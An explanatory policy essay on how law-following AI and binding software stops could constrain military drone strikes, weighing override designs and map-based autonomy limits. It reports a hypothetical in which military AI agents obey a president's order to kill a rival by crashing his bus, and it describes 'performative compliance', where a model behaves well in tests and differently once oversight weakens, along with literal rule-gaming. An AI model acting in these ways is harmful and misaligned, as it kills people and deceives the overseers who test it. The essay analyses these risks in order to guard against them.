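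In one scenario, set in 2032, a US president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election opponent, an order that human officers might have refused. The agents hack the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

The same reasoning applies to a commander who knowingly orders a drone to attack civilians. If the agent flying the drone refuses and nobody in the chain of command can make it fire, the civilians' protection doesn't depend on anyone's conscience. Arkin's governor needed programmers to turn each rule into a formula, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to read the law and reason about it directly. O'Keefe and colleagues don't require these agents to obey every law perfectly, and they leave open how much legal risk an agent may take.

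Participants raised several objections at the workshop that Lawfare reported on, which three of the paper's four authors helped to organise. One was that proportionality is hard to turn into a formula, which was also a problem for Arkin's governor. Another was that the law of war mostly regulates how armed forces use weapons, not how engineers design them. Some participants also worried that giving legal duties to AI would draw attention away from its developers. The proportionality objection is serious for disputed strikes, but it has little force against a refusal to kill civilians deliberately, because that refusal requires no weighing of military advantage.

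In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises a more technical objection, that no current method can guarantee that an advanced AI will keep to the law. A model may show "performative compliance", obeying in tests and behaving differently once oversight weakens. It may also follow the letter of a rule and miss its purpose, as when an agent refuses to "attack the ambulance" but agrees to hit a vehicle at the ambulance's coordinates. These risks are a good reason to monitor the agent after deployment, as Hernandez Delgado proposes, and to keep the human checks, but they don't show that the agent should obey illegal orders.

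The agent also needs to know the facts. A commander who lies about who is in a building can make an unlawful order look lawful, and understanding the law better won't help the agent detect the lie. Even when the agent has the facts right, its decisions can be no better than the law it follows. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists as open questions whether legal rules are too lenient or too strict for this purpose, and whether AI should give effect to unjust laws.

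### Who controls a binding rule?

People can rewrite even binding rules, a problem O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge but don't solve. The US president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If military AI agents accepted those interpretations, a president could remove an unwelcome refusal with a memo. If the agents ignored them, their designers' reading of the law would override an elected government's.

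The agents could instead predict how a court would rule. But O'Keefe and colleagues note that many rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court, and the rules on individual strikes are probably among them. Where courts do rule, a single district judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every agent at once. They suggest giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. They also raise the possibility of chips that run only certified agents, which would give a lot of power to whoever issues the certificates.

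Simpler checks have the same weakness. A ministry can edit a no-strike list, lower a threshold or buy a drone without the lock. A US government that forbids its suppliers from blocking systems its forces depend on would be very unlikely to accept a rule that only a supplier could lift.

A determined government can therefore change any rule, but a rule can still bind the crew and the commander during a strike. This protection is useful because changing a rule takes longer than clicking past a warning, and more people are likely to notice a change that affects every later strike. For the protection to work, the people who want the strike should have no power to change the rule, and each change should list who approved it, the reason and an expiry date.

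### Two vehicles with a red cross

Suppose a drone's software rejects any vehicle marked with a red cross. Two marked vehicles appear in the same week:

- **A disguised missile launcher.** Enemy soldiers painted the cross on its roof last night. The drone crew has just watched it fire a missile. The paint doesn't turn it into a medical vehicle, so it remains a lawful target.
- **A real ambulance.** The crew sees men slide a long object into the back and takes it for a rocket. It is a folded stretcher.

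The crew gets the same rejection both times and is equally sure that the software is wrong.

However, a visible missile launch is much stronger evidence of a military vehicle than a long object is. Suppose that 5 of every 100 vehicles with a red cross in this area are actually military, which gives odds of 1 to 19. If a long object is three times as likely to appear with a military vehicle as with an ambulance, the odds rise to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. If a visible missile launch is 1,000 times as likely, the odds become 1,000 to 19, or about 98%. Under the decision rule given earlier, attacking the launcher makes sense unless hitting a real ambulance is more than about 53 times as bad as letting a launcher go.

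These numbers change if the trick works. Once half of the marked vehicles are military, the long object alone puts the probability that a marked vehicle is military at 75%. A binding stop that the enemy can exploit therefore shields more military vehicles from attack, and real ambulances also look more suspicious.

The table runs six designs through both cases.

| What an override requires | The launcher | The ambulance |
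| --- | --- | --- |
| A second approver | The crew can attack once the approver has seen the launch video | Survives if the approver examines the video and doesn't just accept the crew's account |
| A more senior approver | The crew can probably attack, perhaps too late | Survives if the senior officer really reconsiders the case |
| A delay | May escape or fire again | Has a better chance if the crew keeps watching |
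| New evidence | The crew can attack, because the launch is separate evidence | Survives, because the crew has only its own reading of the picture |
| Nothing beforehand, but an automatic record and later review | The crew can attack at once | Probably doesn't survive, unless the prospect of a review makes the crew hesitate |
| Nothing is enough: a binding stop for marked vehicles | Escapes | Survives, if the software detects the cross |

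Requiring new evidence separates the two cases best. The evidence should concern this particular vehicle and be more than a second opinion on what the software has already examined. But crews may learn to type whatever the system accepts, or may rely on an informant who is wrong, so somebody has to test the evidence.

A second approver could come from outside the unit. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that any headquarters sharing responsibility for an area should be able to authorise strikes there, so that busy teams can pass targets to others. They propose this for speed, but it could also supply an approver who hasn't spent an hour following the vehicle. A more senior officer has more authority but not necessarily more information, and may simply trust the person on the phone, as Gersten's account of his calls to Austin suggests.

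Software could also help, and the War on the Rocks essay proposes using AI as a "live red team" that keeps testing proposed strikes against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. In the ambulance case, it might point out that a stretcher is also long. The essay says that questioning the software's reasoning may use up the time the software saves, and calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. But only rejected targets would need extra time for a possible override. If the software rejected 50 of those 1,000 targets, spending ten minutes on each would take a little over eight hours, about one officer's shift.

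A delay without new information only postpones the same decision. Recording overrides can't prevent a strike on an ambulance, but it takes little effort and belongs in every design, since otherwise nobody can find out which overrides were mistakes.

The binding stop protects the ambulance most reliably but is also the easiest to exploit. It would work better for objects that are hard to fake and seldom change, such as large hospitals at registered coordinates. For a vehicle with a painted cross, it seems better to allow an override only with new evidence and the approval of an outsider.

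Even a registered hospital can close, or lose its protection through military use, so a higher headquarters must be able to take it off the list. That decision should take hours, with time for any warning the law requires, and should not be made during a strike. Troops under fire from the hospital could still shoot back, within the law, with the weapons they have, but could not use the locked drone. Soldiers may die as a result. A force that finds this unacceptable needs an exception for self-defence, which would mean the stop is no longer fully binding.

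### Dividing authority on a map

Carey proposes using a map to decide how much a drone may do by itself. The proposal responds to the war in Ukraine, where jamming and the sheer number of drones often make it impossible for a person to approve each attack. It works in four steps:

1. Testers certify how reliably each system can carry out particular tasks, such as attacking one type of target on its own.
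2. The commander divides the battlefield into cells and gives each one a risk level, a limit on autonomy and a time window.
3. The crew loads the map before launch, so the limits still apply if the drone loses its link.
4. The drone changes mode when it crosses a boundary or a window closes. When a window expires, it drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new map.

In an empty cell, a drone with a suitable rating may attack by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only drones with a higher rating may do so, and the others need direct human control. Armed forces already use maps this way to mark no-fire areas and "kill boxes", zones that commanders open to attack for a set time.

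These limits restrict only the machine, so a commander could still attack near the hospital by controlling the drone directly. But the same map could limit overrides. In open country, the crew might override a "cannot tell" result after recording a reason. In a village, the crew would need new evidence and an outside approver. At a registered hospital, nobody involved in the strike could override the result.

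The lorry would then start in a cell where the crew could act on the patrol's report, and four minutes later enter one where the crew could not. The tighter restriction fits the growing danger to civilians, but it also gives the crew a reason to hurry before the lorry enters the second cell. A map also protects places better than vehicles. A real ambulance crossing an open field would be in a cell where the crew has the most freedom, so the rule for marked vehicles would have to apply in every cell.

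The map also has to be up to date. Lowrance and colleagues report that the US Army's artillery software can already check a strike against mapped restrictions, but that leaders usually confirm the result with other staff, probably because they doubt that the software has the latest information. Carey accepts that the main task is keeping the map accurate as the battle moves. Position errors matter too, because a drone's estimate of its location gradually gets worse without satellite navigation. Carey would not certify a drone to act alone in a cell if its position error could exceed what the cell allows.
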